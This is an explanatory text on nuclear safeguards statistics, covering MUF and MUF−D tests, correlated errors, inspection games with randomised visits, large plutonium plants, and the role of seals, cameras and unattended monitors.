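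Using instruments or laboratories that do not share an error reduces the combined error. In an example for a low-enriched uranium plant, the inspectors' laboratory errors contribute a standard deviation of 181 kg if one laboratory analyses all the samples. Spreading the same samples over four laboratories reduces this to 123 kg, because each laboratory has its own calibration error and the errors partly cancel.

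### Diversion into MUF and diversion into D

The balance described so far uses only the operator's figures, which a state can falsify to hide a diversion. Inspectors therefore measure some of the items themselves. For each stratum, they average the differences between the operator's values and their own, then multiply the average by the number of items in the stratum. The D statistic is the sum of these results, with strata in the beginning inventory and inputs counted as positive and strata in the outputs and ending inventory counted as negative. It estimates how far the operator's errors or falsifications have shifted MUF. Subtracting D from MUF gives MUF−D, the inspectors' estimate of the missing material.

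The manual explains the three statistics with a plant that starts with 1,000 units, receives 500, ships 800 and should end with 700. After inspectors verify the beginning inventory, the operator removes 100 units. If measurements are perfect and inspectors check everything, the results are as follows.

| How the operator records the loss | MUF | D | MUF−D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the true ending inventory of 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
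| Reports 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Overstates shipments by 20 and the ending inventory by 30 | 50 | −50 | 100 |

In the first row, diversion into MUF, the operator leaves the gap in the books and hopes it will pass for measurement error. In the second, diversion into D, the operator closes the gap with false entries, which only the inspectors' measurements can reveal. MUF−D is the full 100 units in every row.

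This works only for material that inspectors have the opportunity to measure. If the operator removes material before presenting the inventory and never enters it in the books, this plant's material balance will not show the removal. The manual therefore recommends also comparing one plant's reported shipments with the next plant's reported receipts.

With real measurements, MUF−D has an error of its own, and its variance depends on which errors the two sides share:

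Var(MUF−D) = Var(D) − Var(MUF) + 2V₀.

V₀ is the part of the variance of MUF that comes from systematic errors common to the operator and inspectors, such as those that arise when both take samples in the same way. These errors remain because comparing two measurements cannot reveal an error they share. The operator's own systematic errors drop out because they affect MUF and D equally.

At the low-enriched uranium plant, V₀ is zero. MUF has a standard deviation of 212 kg and D has one of 293 kg. If the two were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of 362 kg. The correct figure is 202 kg, so MUF−D is more precise than either MUF or D.

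### When the manual multiplies and when it refuses

The next quantity in the manual is the overall probability of detecting a goal amount when the diverter can divide it among three methods. The diverter can falsify some items by a large or medium amount, which random sampling with yes-or-no tests (attributes tests) should find. It can falsify many items by amounts too small for those tests to detect, which is called diversion into D. Or it can take material without altering the records, which is called diversion into MUF.

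Inspectors can respond with either of two combinations of tests. One consists of the attributes tests and a test of MUF−D. For this combination the manual multiplies:

Q = β^a × Q(MUF−D),

where Q is the overall non-detection probability, a is the share of the goal amount that the diverter takes through large and medium falsifications, and Q(MUF−D) is the probability that MUF−D stays below its alarm threshold. The reason given is simply that the tests are independent.

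That is correct under the manual's assumption that the instruments recognise every large or medium defect in the sample, because the attributes tests then miss the diversion only if the random sample happens to contain none of those defects. But inspectors use the same precise measurements to look for medium defects and to calculate D. A calibration error that hides medium defects can also distort MUF−D, in which case the two results are not independent.

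The alternative is to test D and MUF separately, alongside the attributes tests. D and MUF are correlated because both use the operator's data, and according to the manual, ignoring this correlation can lead to "totally erroneous conclusions". The manual therefore doesn't multiply their separate probabilities. It finds the probability that both stay below their thresholds using the bivariate normal distribution, which describes two normal variables with a given correlation.

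For each combination, the manual's calculation searches for the split that gives the diverter the best chance. At the uranium plant, β for the attributes tests is 0.05 and the false alarm probability for the accountancy tests is 5%. At the mixed-oxide plant, the values are 0.2 and 2.5%.

| Plant and goal amount | Worst-case non-detection with MUF−D | Worst-case non-detection with separate D and MUF tests |
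|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium, 1,500 kg | 0.0695 | At least 0.0951 |
| Mixed oxide, 8 kg of plutonium | 0.5855 | At least 0.7733 |

The figures for separate tests are lower limits because the manual tried only a limited number of splits. Even so, MUF−D is clearly better in the worst case at both plants. The diverter's best strategy also depends on the tests. At the uranium plant, the best split against MUF−D is 1,050 kg through large and medium falsifications and 450 kg into MUF. Against separate tests, the best split the manual found is 375 kg through large and medium falsifications, 750 kg into D and 375 kg into MUF.

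Separate tests do better than MUF−D against some strategies. If the diverter at the mixed-oxide plant hides all 8 kg in MUF, it escapes detection with probability 0.59 against MUF−D and 0.45 against separate tests, because MUF alone has a smaller error than MUF−D. But a diverter who expects separate tests would hide half of the plutonium in D, which would raise its chance of escaping detection to 0.77. Choosing how to split the plutonium between MUF and D helps the diverter much less against MUF−D, because MUF−D responds to the total.

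The results for the mixed-oxide plant also show that one measure can contribute little when another is weak. The diverter's best strategy against MUF−D uses no large or medium falsifications. Inspectors could measure fewer items, letting β for the attributes tests rise from 0.2 to 0.34, without improving the diverter's best chance.

### How much the correlation matters

Suppose the operator's instruments read high during the ending inventory. The recorded inventory is then too large, so MUF falls and a diversion into MUF becomes harder to detect. But when inspectors measure the same items, they get lower values than the operator, which moves D towards an alarm. Because the same error makes an alarm less likely in one test and more likely in the other, the two statistics are negatively correlated when the sign of D is reversed so that high values mean an alarm in both. With no diversion, the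 correlation is −0.57 at the uranium plant and −0.50 at the mixed-oxide plant.

The table compares the manual's joint calculation with the result of multiplying, using the same false alarm probability for D and MUF.

| Plant and split of the goal amount | Non-detection if multiplied | Joint non-detection |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium: half into D, half into MUF | 0.027 | 0.0098 |
| Uranium: a quarter through large and medium falsifications, half into D, a quarter into MUF | 0.131 | 0.099 |
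| Uranium: all into D | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| Mixed oxide: half into D, half into MUF | 0.778 | 0.767 |

In all four cases, multiplying the tests' non-detection probabilities would overstate the diverter's chance of escaping detection, by a factor of nearly three in the first row and by much less in the others. At the mixed-oxide plant the error hardly matters, because both tests usually miss the diversion.

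The correlation also affects where inspectors should set the alarm thresholds. If D and MUF were independent, a false alarm probability of 2.53% for each would give 5% overall. In 1980, Avenhaus and Beedgen calculated which pair of false alarm probabilities minimises the diverter's best chance of escaping detection for a given correlation. For the uranium plant, the values taken from their graph in the manual are 3.5% for D and 2.1% for MUF. Among the splits tried in the manual, this lowers the worst-case non-detection probability from 0.103 to 0.095. At the mixed-oxide plant, it falls from 0.794 to 0.773.

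Part of this gain comes from accepting more false alarms. The false alarm probabilities of the two tests for the uranium plant add up to 5.6%. With this negative correlation, the tests almost never raise a false alarm together, so the overall false alarm probability is also about 5.6%, rather than 5%.

The joint calculation also assumes that the diverter decides on the split before knowing the measurement errors. A real operator can calculate a provisional MUF first and then falsify just enough entries to bring it below the threshold, which would make the MUF test worthless. Testing MUF−D avoids this problem because each kilogram hidden by falsification lowers MUF by a kilogram and, on average, D by a kilogram too.

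Falsification can also make the results more variable. If the diverter changes some items more than others, D depends on which items the inspectors pick. According to *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* (1987), a conference paper, detection probabilities "can be far too optimistic" if analysts assume a normal distribution and use the standard deviation for an honest plant. The IAEA's manual corrects for this by multiplying the random part of D's variance by a factor of up to four. For 1,500 kg diverted into D at the uranium plant, the calculated probability that a test of D alone misses the diversion is 0.049 with the correction and 0.008 without it.

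### Why successive balances are correlated

The closing inventory of one accounting period is the opening inventory of the next. If the operator overstates it by 2 kg, MUF is 2 kg too low in the first period and 2 kg too high in the second. The errors in successive MUF values therefore tend to have opposite signs.

Suppose every inventory has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 kg, and inputs and outputs together add an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 kg in each period. The variance of each balance is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 kg². Two consecutive balances share an inventory, which gives them a covariance of −4 kg² and a correlation of −4/9.

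An analyst who knows this correlation can remove it by adding 4/9 of the first balance to the second. The result is uncorrelated with the first balance and has a standard deviation of 2.7 kg instead of 3 kg. In a longer series, the analyst can do the same by predicting each balance from the earlier ones and testing only the difference between the balance and its prediction. If the errors are normally distributed, these differences are independent, so their non-detection probabilities can be multiplied.

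Shared calibration raises the correlation between balances. If the 1 kg error in the flows comes from one instrument whose error is the same all year, it adds 1 kg² to the covariance of every pair of balances. The correlation between neighbours rises only from −4/9 to −3/9, but the effect on the annual total is large. When an analyst adds up twelve monthly balances, the eleven inventories in between cancel. The standard deviation of the total is 4.5 kg if the flow errors are independent and 12.3 kg if they are all the same. With a false alarm probability of 5%, a test of the annual total would detect a loss of 12 kg with probability 0.85 if the errors are independent and 0.25 if they are the same.

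Closing the balance more often reveals a sudden loss sooner but does little to detect a slow one. Suppose the flow errors are independent and the analyst tests each month separately, with thresholds that keep the false alarm probability for the year at about 5%. If someone takes all 12 kg in one month, that month's test has a 91% chance of detecting the loss, possibly almost a year before the annual test would. If someone takes 1 kg every month, the twelve tests together have at most a 13% chance of detecting the loss, compared with 85% for a test of the annual total.

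The manual cites a general proof that, to maximise the probability of detecting a removal over a fixed time, the operator should divide neither the period nor the material balance area. The manual calls it unfortunate that this conflicts with the aim of finding out quickly when and where material disappeared. In practice an analyst can test both the monthly balances and the running total, but these tests use the same data, so the analyst cannot multiply their non-detection probabilities.

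### Current practice

The IAEA still evaluates balances in much the same way. According to the Joint Research Centre's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), material balance evaluation is the "keystone" of accountancy. It consists of comparing balances with their uncertainties and verifying the state's declarations through independent measurements. (The Joint Research Centre is the European Commission's science service.)

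In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA lists the quantities it tests: MUF, D, individual differences between operator and inspectors, shipper-receiver differences, and MUF−D, which it now calls the inspector's estimate of MUF. It also tracks cumulative MUF over several periods and looks for suspicious trends, including in entries that an operator might use to adjust MUF.

The IAEA also compares σ with an international standard for each type of plant. A plant can meet the standard and still be unable to detect the loss of a goal amount. In the 1982 manual, the standard for uranium fuel plants was 0.3% of throughput or inventory, whichever was larger, which came to 720 kg for the plant in the examples. That plant's calculated σ was 212 kg, low enough to detect a loss of about 700 kg. A plant that only just met the standard could not reliably detect a loss smaller than about 2,400 kg, while the goal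 amount was 1,500 kg.

For plants with a large throughput, the glossary describes near-real-time accountancy. The operator keeps detailed records of every item and inventory change, including measurement uncertainties, and makes them available to the IAEA almost as they arise. Inspectors can then verify the inventory and close balances more often than once a year. Because the process keeps running, some material is inside equipment where nobody can measure it directly, so the operator has to estimate the amounts and their uncertainty using documented techniques. If the operator uses the same estimation method every time, a constant error cancels between two inventories, but an error that changes with the state of the process remains and can look like a loss.

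### Large plutonium plants

Accountancy becomes less useful as plants get larger, because systematic errors grow in proportion to throughput while a significant quantity stays at 8 kg. Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this criticism in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a non-proliferation group in Washington. For a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, he concluded that the smallest loss the annual balance could reliably detect was more than 30 significant quantities.

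Spent fuel contains roughly 1% plutonium, so such a plant separates about 8,000 kg a year. If σ is 1% of that, or 80 kg, the smallest detectable loss is 3.29 × 80 = 263 kg. Better measurements lower this figure but do not solve the problem. If the manual's simplified reprocessing plant processed 20 times as many batches with the same calibration errors, σ would be 47 kg and the smallest detectable loss would be 155 kg, or 19 significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kg, the plant would need a σ of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its throughput.

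Closing the balance every month would help against sudden losses. If σ is 1% of a month's throughput, the smallest detectable loss is about 22 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities. A diverter could also take much less than that each month. The IAEA acknowledged in its 1982 manual that the accuracy of verification would limit accountancy as plants grew.

The usual reply to Miller is that the IAEA supplements the material balance with other measures at such plants. Besides near-real-time accountancy, it can install radiation monitors on the openings through which plutonium could leave, and unattended instruments that measure material as it moves. The IAEA's 2022 glossary also describes a system that automatically matches the operations an operator declares with those that safeguards equipment recorded.

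This is a serious argument, because a diverter who hides plutonium in the measurement errors still has to carry or pipe it out through a wall or a door, where a radiation monitor can detect it however large σ is. The monitor's chance of missing it has no obvious connection with the plant's measurement errors, so the two measures might well be close to independent.

But the reply also implies that the additional measures must provide almost all of the detection probability. If σ is 80 kg, a test with a false alarm probability of 0.05 detects a loss of 8 kg with a probability of only 0.06. To reach an overall detection probability of 0.9, the other measures would need a combined probability of 0.893 even if they were independent of the balance, compared with 0.9 without accountancy.

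The statistical methods in the manual cover only accountancy, so analysts cannot use them to tell whether the other measures achieve this. Analysts can estimate a scale's errors, and how far two material balances share them, from thousands of routine weighings, but they have no comparable record of attempts to get plutonium past a monitor.

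## Game theory and random inspection against a diverter who chooses

An analyst who uses game theory does not need to estimate how likely a diverter is to choose each route. The analyst instead looks for the inspection plan that performs best against the diverter's best response. Melvin Dresher published what was probably the first such model in 1962, with a nuclear test ban as one possible use, according to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020). *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats the subject as an extension of statistical testing in which an opponent chooses what the test has to detect.

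### The detection probability an inspector can guarantee

An inspection game has two players, the inspectors and the operator or state they inspect. The analyst lists each player's strategies and assigns both players a payoff for every combination. If the payoff is the detection probability, which inspectors want to raise and the diverter wants to lower, the game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss.

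Suppose inspectors have time to visit only one of two stores. If the diverter has taken material from the store they visit, they detect it with probability 0.9 in the first store and 0.6 in the second. If they always visit the same store, the diverter can take material from the other without being detected. If they choose the first store with probability p, they detect a diversion there with probability 0.9p and a diversion from the second store with probability 0.6(1 − p). These are equal when p = 0.4, and the inspectors then detect the diversion with probability 0.36 whichever store the diverter chooses.

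The diverter can hold the detection probability to 0.36 by choosing the first store with probability 0.4. Neither side can then do better by changing its strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is a saddle point, and 0.36 is the highest detection probability inspectors can guarantee. They have to visit the second store more often, even though a visit there is less likely to detect a diversion, because otherwise the diverter would always use it.

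An analyst with a fixed list of scenarios would calculate a plan's probability of detecting each one. Always visiting the first store gives a probability of 0.9 for diversion from that store and zero for diversion from the second. Always visiting the second store instead leaves diversion from the first undetected. The game also accounts for how the diverter responds to each change of plan, and it allows plans that choose a store at random. Like any worst-case figure, the guaranteed detection probability of 0.36 covers only the stores on the analyst's list.

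Inspectors can also guarantee a detection probability without choosing anything at random. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) considers a country that may vary the distance between reactor and detector, within an agreed range, to keep the power of its submarine reactors secret. To keep false alarms below 5% at every distance, inspectors have to set a high alarm threshold, which makes a real diversion harder to detect. They calculate the detection probability for the arrangement that is worst for them, so the probability is at least that high whichever arrangement the country chooses.

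### Two measures on two routes

Random choices by the inspectors can also help when measures are weak on the same route. Suppose two measures each detect a diversion with probability 0.9 on route A and 0.1 on route B, and are independent on either route. If the routes are equally likely, each measure has an average miss probability of 0.5, and multiplying these averages gives a joint miss probability of 0.25. The correct figure is (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41, and a diverter who chooses route B escapes detection with probability 0.81.

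Now suppose inspectors can aim each measure at either route. A measure detects diversion with probability 0.9 on the route they aim it at and 0.1 on the other, and the diverter cannot see which route they chose.

| How inspectors aim the two measures | Joint miss on route A | Joint miss on route B | Guaranteed detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at route A | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Both at the same route, chosen by one coin toss | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
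| Each at a route chosen by its own coin toss | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| One at each route | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The analyst's figure of 0.25 is correct in the third row, where separate coin tosses make the two misses independent on either route. Inspectors can create independence through their own random choices, as they do when they draw samples. They can do better here by aiming one measure at each route, so that one is strong when the other is weak. This lowers the joint miss probability to 0.09.

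### Random visits and evidence that fades

A visit can reveal a diversion only while evidence of it remains. Suppose inspectors visit a plant in four randomly chosen months of the year, and a diversion leaves evidence for three months, during which any visit will reveal it. There are 495 ways to choose four months out of twelve, and 126 of them include none of those three months. The detection probability is therefore 1 − 126/495 = 0.745.

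If inspectors instead decided each month separately, with a one-third chance of a visit, the detection probability would be 1 − (2/3)³ = 0.704. Choosing exactly four months gives a higher detection probability because visits in different months are then negatively correlated. If one month has no visit, all four visits must fall in the other eleven, so a visit in the next month becomes more likely.

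Inspectors maximise the probability of timely detection by dividing the year into periods as long as the time allowed for detection and visiting at the end of each period with a fixed probability. Sanborn published this result in 1992, and Sanborn and Lu report it in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*. Neither of the schemes above is therefore the best use of four visits. The table applies the result to four visits a year.

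| How long evidence lasts | Known visit every third month | Four months at random | Separate draw each month | Random choice among period ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Two months | 0 | 0.576 | 0.556 | 0.667 |
| Three months | 1 | 0.745 | 0.704 | 1 |

If evidence lasts two months, the year has six periods, and inspectors visit at the end of each with probability 4/6. No plan with four visits can guarantee a higher chance of detection, because a diverter can pick one of the six periods at random and four visits can cover at most four of them. Choosing four months at random does worse because two visits sometimes fall in the same period, where the second adds nothing.

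If evidence of a diversion lasts three months, inspectors do not need surprise, because a visit every third month on a known date detects every diversion. This is true only if the diverter cannot remove the evidence sooner. If an operator can put the pipes back with a week's warning, he can remove the evidence just before the visit, and the detection probability falls from one to zero.

The best plan therefore depends heavily on an estimate of how long evidence lasts, which may be wrong. If inspectors expect evidence to last two months and visit only in even-numbered months, a diverter who can clear it away in one month will act in an odd-numbered month and escape detection. Spreading the visits at random over all twelve months would still give a detection probability of 0.333. *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021) makes the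 duration of the evidence an explicit input. For any random scheme, it derives the probability of detecting misuse of a plant before the evidence disappears, and it presents prototype software for IAEA planners.

### How much surprise is worth

Inspectors may care about how long a diversion goes undetected, rather than whether they detect it by a deadline. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, studied this for a German store where spent reactor fuel is kept in casks under seal. A full check at the end of the year is certain to reveal a broken seal. Inspectors also make one unannounced visit, after the first, second or third quarter. The operator can break a seal at the start of any quarter, just after any visit made then. The table gives the number of quarters until detection. It omits the fourth quarter because starting then is never better for the operator than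 starting in the third.

| Operator breaks a seal at the start of | Visit after first quarter | Visit after second quarter | Visit after third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second quarter | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Third quarter | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The inspectors' best strategy is to choose the three dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The average time to detection is then 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months, whichever of the three quarters the operator picks. If the operator knew the visit would come at mid-year, detection would take at most six months, so randomizing the date shortens the time by only half a month.

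Even that half month depends on the operator deciding before the year begins. If the operator can watch for the visit and then decide, inspectors can guarantee no better than an average of two quarters, the same as with the known date. Sanborn had made this objection to an earlier model by Canty and Avenhaus, in which random visits led to faster detection than regular ones. According to Sanborn and Lu, he showed that for a wide class of strategies this advantage disappears if the diverter doesn't have to commit in advance.

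Surprise helps much more if the inspectors must detect the diversion within one quarter. They then choose each date with probability 1/3 and have a one-in-three chance of detecting the diversion in time. If the operator knows the date, they have no chance, because the operator avoids that quarter. Avenhaus and Krieger still prefer to measure the time to detection, because governments may take weeks or months to react, which is much longer than the deadline.

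They also let inspectors check only some of the seals. In a store with 100 casks, where the operator breaks one seal, inspectors who check n seals on a visit miss the broken one with probability β = 1 − n/100. If the operator can watch for visits, the average time to detection is 4/(2 − β) quarters with one visit and 4/(3 − 2β) with two. To keep that average to 2.25 quarters, inspectors can check 78 seals on one visit or 39 on each of two. Both plans check 78 seals in total, so the choice depends on the cost of an extra trip.

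If inspectors use other measures on the same visit, the study multiplies the non-detection probabilities to get β, provided the measures are independent, which the game does not test.

### Keeping the schedule unpredictable

Fixing the number of visits creates a weakness that the figure of 0.745 does not reflect. An operator that knows inspectors come four times a year can count the visits. With probability 126/495, or about one year in four, all four fall in the first nine months, leaving the operator at least three months in which it cannot be caught. A state could wait for such a year and divert material without risk.

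In *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (2018), Krieger and Avenhaus compare two games that differ only in whether the number of visits is fixed or an average, and note that the fixed-number version has no deterrent effect. With a separate draw each month, the operator always faces a detection probability of 0.704, however many visits it has already seen. But the workload is uneven. With an average of four visits a year, about 7% of years would have seven or more, and just under 1% would have none.

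Short notice also protects the inspection schedule, by leaving the operator too little time to react. In 1983 the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, a group of governments and inspectorates, agreed on unannounced access to the centrifuge halls of enrichment plants to detect secret production of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors would come between four and twelve times a year on average, depending on how long an operator would need to modify the plant and produce a significant quantity.

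At plants that make reactor fuel, material passes through between inspectors' visits. The operator therefore declares each item to an electronic mailbox and keeps it for an agreed residence time, during which inspectors may arrive and measure it. Sanborn and Lu review three field trials. At a General Electric plant in the United States, inspectors came on two hours' notice in 1989 and 1990, but without a working mailbox they could not meet their goal of covering the whole flow. A 1993 trial at a Westinghouse plant added the mailbox and was largely successful, with eight random inspections in about six months, although a small percentage of the items left too soon for inspectors to check them.

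That small percentage matters if the operator can decide which items leave early. It would hardly change an average over all items, but a diverter would falsify only the items that never stay long enough, and random visits would have no chance of finding them. In a Swedish trial in 1995 and 1996, inspectors could reach the process within 30 minutes and had access to almost all the material in the plant, but they lacked the resources to measure enough of it to achieve an adequate detection probability for defects.

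The number of visits is also a problem across whole countries. For spent fuel stores in the European Union, the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate, agreed on a number of unannounced IAEA visits. Avenhaus and Krieger reconstruct the rule as requiring that each store have at least a 20% chance of a visit in a year, and say nobody has justified it. For Germany's 16 stores, this meant four visits. If a visit has to come within a quarter of the diversion, a state can choose any of the 16 stores and any of three quarters of the year, which gives 48 combinations. The four visits cover at most four of these, so they can guarantee a detection probability of only one in twelve. Euratom also carries out regular inspections in addition to these visits.

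### The best split over many strata

A diverter can also choose how much to take from each stratum. Under the sampling formula with unrounded defect numbers, the split does not affect the overall detection probability. In practice it can matter, because items come in whole numbers and instruments detect large defects more easily than small ones. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, treat finding the diverter's best split as an optimisation problem. The diverter minimises the overall detection probability, subject to taking at least one significant quantity in total and no more from any stratum than it contains.

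For each stratum and each amount taken, Bevill and colleagues first find the number of items over which the diverter should spread the loss. An inspector's measurement reveals a defect if it differs from the declared value by more than three standard deviations. The detection probability jumps where the diverter needs one more item, so an ordinary optimisation routine can settle on a split that is better than nearby splits but not the best overall. Bevill and colleagues therefore search every point on a grid of amounts.

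Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because each additional stratum multiplies the number of combinations. Dynamic programming avoids this by merging two strata at a time. For each total amount taken from the first two strata, the program keeps only the split with the lowest detection probability. It then treats the pair as a single stratum, adds the third and repeats. In an example with three strata, checking 810,000 combinations took 15 seconds, while dynamic programming found the same answer in less than 0.3 seconds.

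That example is an enrichment plant with realistic but invented data, and cylinders of depleted, natural and enriched uranium. A diverter who takes everything from one stratum faces a detection probability of at least 13.2%. Splitting the diversion between strata can lower this to 11.2%. The diverter empties one cylinder of enriched uranium, which holds 0.8 of a significant quantity, and takes the rest from the depleted uranium to avoid tampering with a second enriched cylinder. In another example, with four plutonium strata, splitting lowers the minimum detection probability from 90.8% to 84.6%, which raises the diverter's chance of escaping detection by two-thirds.

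These results may still be too favourable to the inspectors, because a coarse grid can leave out the diverter's best split. The calculated detection probability is therefore often too high and never too low. In the plutonium example, it fell from 90.8% on the coarsest grid to 84.6% as the grid became finer.

Independence makes the shortcut valid. The program can discard an inferior split of the first two strata because the other strata multiply the non-detection probabilities of all such splits by the same factor. If one badly calibrated instrument can affect several strata, that factor can differ between splits, and the program may discard a split that would have turned out best for the diverter. Bevill and colleagues exclude such shared errors by assuming that measurement errors are purely random.

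Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model For Safeguards*, simulate the inspection of each stratum and combine the results using what they call the "event independence principle". In one example, two strata with detection probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give an overall probability of 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.0015 that comes only from the limited number of simulated inspections. If misses in the two strata had a correlation of 0.2, the overall detection probability would be 0.751, more than 30 standard errors lower.

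### Unknown payoffs, rationality and knowledge of the plan

The detection probability needed to deter a state depends on how the state values the possible outcomes. Suppose it gains d from an undetected diversion, loses b if inspectors detect the diversion, and gets zero if it complies. With detection probability P, it expects to gain (1 − P)d − Pb from diverting, which is negative if P is greater than d/(d + b). If b is nine times d, any P above 0.1 is enough, but if b is a ninth of d, P has to be above 0.9. In 2010 Avenhaus and Krieger wrote that practitioners had not yet estimated d and b, so the theory cannot justify a detection goal of 0.9, or of 0.2.

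They reply that inspectors can choose a good plan without knowing b and d. If b and d are the same for every route, the plan with the highest guaranteed detection probability will deter the state whenever any plan can. The values of b and d then determine only whether that plan is good enough. But routes can differ in value. Plutonium metal is more useful to a weapon maker than plutonium in spent fuel, and a state might accept a greater risk to get it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) allows for repeated diversions with different rewards, with the highest reward when the state has enough material for a bomb, but someone still has to estimate those rewards.

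False alarms cause a similar difficulty. Both sides lose time and trust when one occurs, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and the best plan depends on how much each side wants to avoid them. The 2010 study leaves them out, partly because inspectors can clear up a false alarm about a seal at once.

The guarantee does not require states to be rational, so it also withstands critics' objection that real states may not be. In the example of the two stores, inspectors detect a diversion with probability 0.36 even if the diverter chooses a store out of habit or by mistake. They do lose the chance to exploit the mistake. If the diverter always used the first store, always visiting it would raise the detection probability to 0.9, but the probability would fall to zero as soon as the diverter noticed and switched stores.

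The assumption that the diverter knows the inspection plan covers only the probabilities, not the result of each draw. Inspectors could publish the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 without lowering the guaranteed detection probability of 0.36, as long as they keep each draw secret until they arrive. If visa applications or hotel bookings revealed the destination one time in ten, the guaranteed detection probability would fall to 0.324.

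A more practical objection is that the solved games are very simple. Even with at most two visits to any store, a full model of Germany's 16 stores gives inspectors 193,860 possible plans, which Avenhaus and Krieger considered hardly feasible to analyse in 2010. A modern linear programming solver can handle a zero-sum game of that size, but it cannot supply the detection probabilities that go into the game. The storage model assumes that inspectors who check a broken seal will always recognise that it is broken, and only tests on real seals can show how often they do.

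## Equipment tests of seals and cameras, and the rule of two devices

A seal's value depends on an earlier measurement, because the seal gives no information about what is inside the container. If inspectors measured the contents in March and find the seal intact in June, they can use the March result again. Cameras and unattended radiation monitors serve the same purpose where material has to move or the operator needs regular access. *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, reports that the IAEA used about 30,000 passive seals and 2,000 active seals a year around 2006. Active seals have electronics that log every opening.

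### How devices preserve a measurement

The IAEA's most common seal is a metal capsule that encloses the ends of a wire. Random scratches inside the capsule identify it, so inspectors remove it and send it to Vienna for checking. An electronic seal sends light pulses through a fibre-optic cable and records when the cable opens. Inspectors can read it on site. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA treats the seal, the wire and the container as one system and requires inspectors to examine all three. If the container has a hole in it, an intact seal does not show that the contents are undisturbed.

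Richter explains in *Containment and Surveillance*, a survey of the equipment, that a camera should record at least two images of any removal so that inspectors can tell which way the item moved. If the fastest possible removal takes 20 minutes, a picture every ten minutes is enough. That produces almost 13,000 images in three months, most of which show nothing of interest. Recording only when the scene changes can cut the number by a factor of up to 20. The digital camera that the IAEA introduced around 2000 could run on its battery for ten days at ten-minute intervals, but for only one day at one-minute intervals. Taking pictures more often to catch faster movements therefore shortens the time the camera can keep recording during a power cut.

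Cameras can also cover the delay in short-notice inspections. After inspectors from the Brazilian–Argentine agency ABACC announce a visit, they may take up to two hours to reach the place they want to see. Sandia developed a camera system with ABACC that takes pictures quickly enough to cover this gap. The value of the inspection then depends partly on the camera, so an analyst can't treat the two as independent chances of detection.

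Unattended monitors apply the same idea to material in transit. A report by Argonne National Laboratory on storing spent fuel for more than 50 years describes the system at the Embalse reactor in Argentina. The operator welds spent fuel into a basket and takes it in a shielded flask to a concrete silo. Neutron detectors on the flask confirm that it contains nuclear material, and a camera on the truck records the journey. Gamma-ray monitors on the silo confirm that the basket has gone in, and would detect it being removed before the operator welds the silo shut and the IAEA seals it. Inspectors come for a week every 45 days to compare the recordings with the operator's declarations, and make unannounced visits in between.

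A gap at any stage breaks continuity of knowledge for the whole transfer. Suppose a transfer has four stages, and a single device keeps working throughout each stage with probability 0.98. If the stages are independent, the probability of unbroken coverage is 0.98⁴, or about 0.92. With two independent devices at each stage, the probability that every stage has at least one working device is about 0.998.

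### Why devices complement accountancy

Richter reads the safeguards agreement between the IAEA and the European Union's non-nuclear-weapon states as giving accountancy the fundamental role and devices an auxiliary one. Devices register anomalies while inspectors are away, but they can't measure how much material is missing or correct a bad measurement. If a cask already contained a dummy fuel assembly when inspectors sealed it, an intact seal won't reveal the dummy.

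Richter also argues that nobody can determine a detection probability for a facility where inspectors make only qualitative measurements or none. He thinks the IAEA can calculate one only where operators regularly measure inventories and flows to find the material unaccounted for. Like Marvin Miller, he questions the significance of even that probability for a large plant.

This is too strong as a general statement. Looking for the blue glow of spent fuel is a qualitative check, but the sampling plans for spent fuel ponds assign it a detection probability, because field trials showed which defects the instruments can detect. Richter's argument works much better for seals and cameras. Inspectors can choose at random which seals to check, but their chance of recognising a skilled forgery depends on what the state can do.

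The legal texts date from a time when inspectors could reach most material. Richter points out that much of this material is now inside heavily shielded pipework, or in thick-walled casks that nobody intends to open for an inventory. The IAEA therefore relies most on devices in places where it has the least basis for calculating a detection probability.

### Attempts to calculate the combined effect

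In its 1982 manual on statistics, the IAEA listed the overall effectiveness of containment, surveillance and accountancy among matters still under development. The European Safeguards Research and Development Association (ESARDA) already had a working group on containment and surveillance, which began work in June 1979. Crutzen (1980), in *Report on the Work of the ESARDA Working Group on Containment and Surveillance*, lists the group's aims, which included quantifying the assurance that devices give, both alone and combined with accountancy. By the time of the report, the group had agreed on a procedure for the devices alone.

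*A Methodology for Evaluation of Containment and Surveillance Safeguards System Performance*, by Ellwein, McCord and colleagues, gives a method for calculating a system's performance as a detection probability that depends on how much material the diverter takes and over what period. An analyst would need the result in this form to combine it with accountancy, which also depends on the amount and the time.

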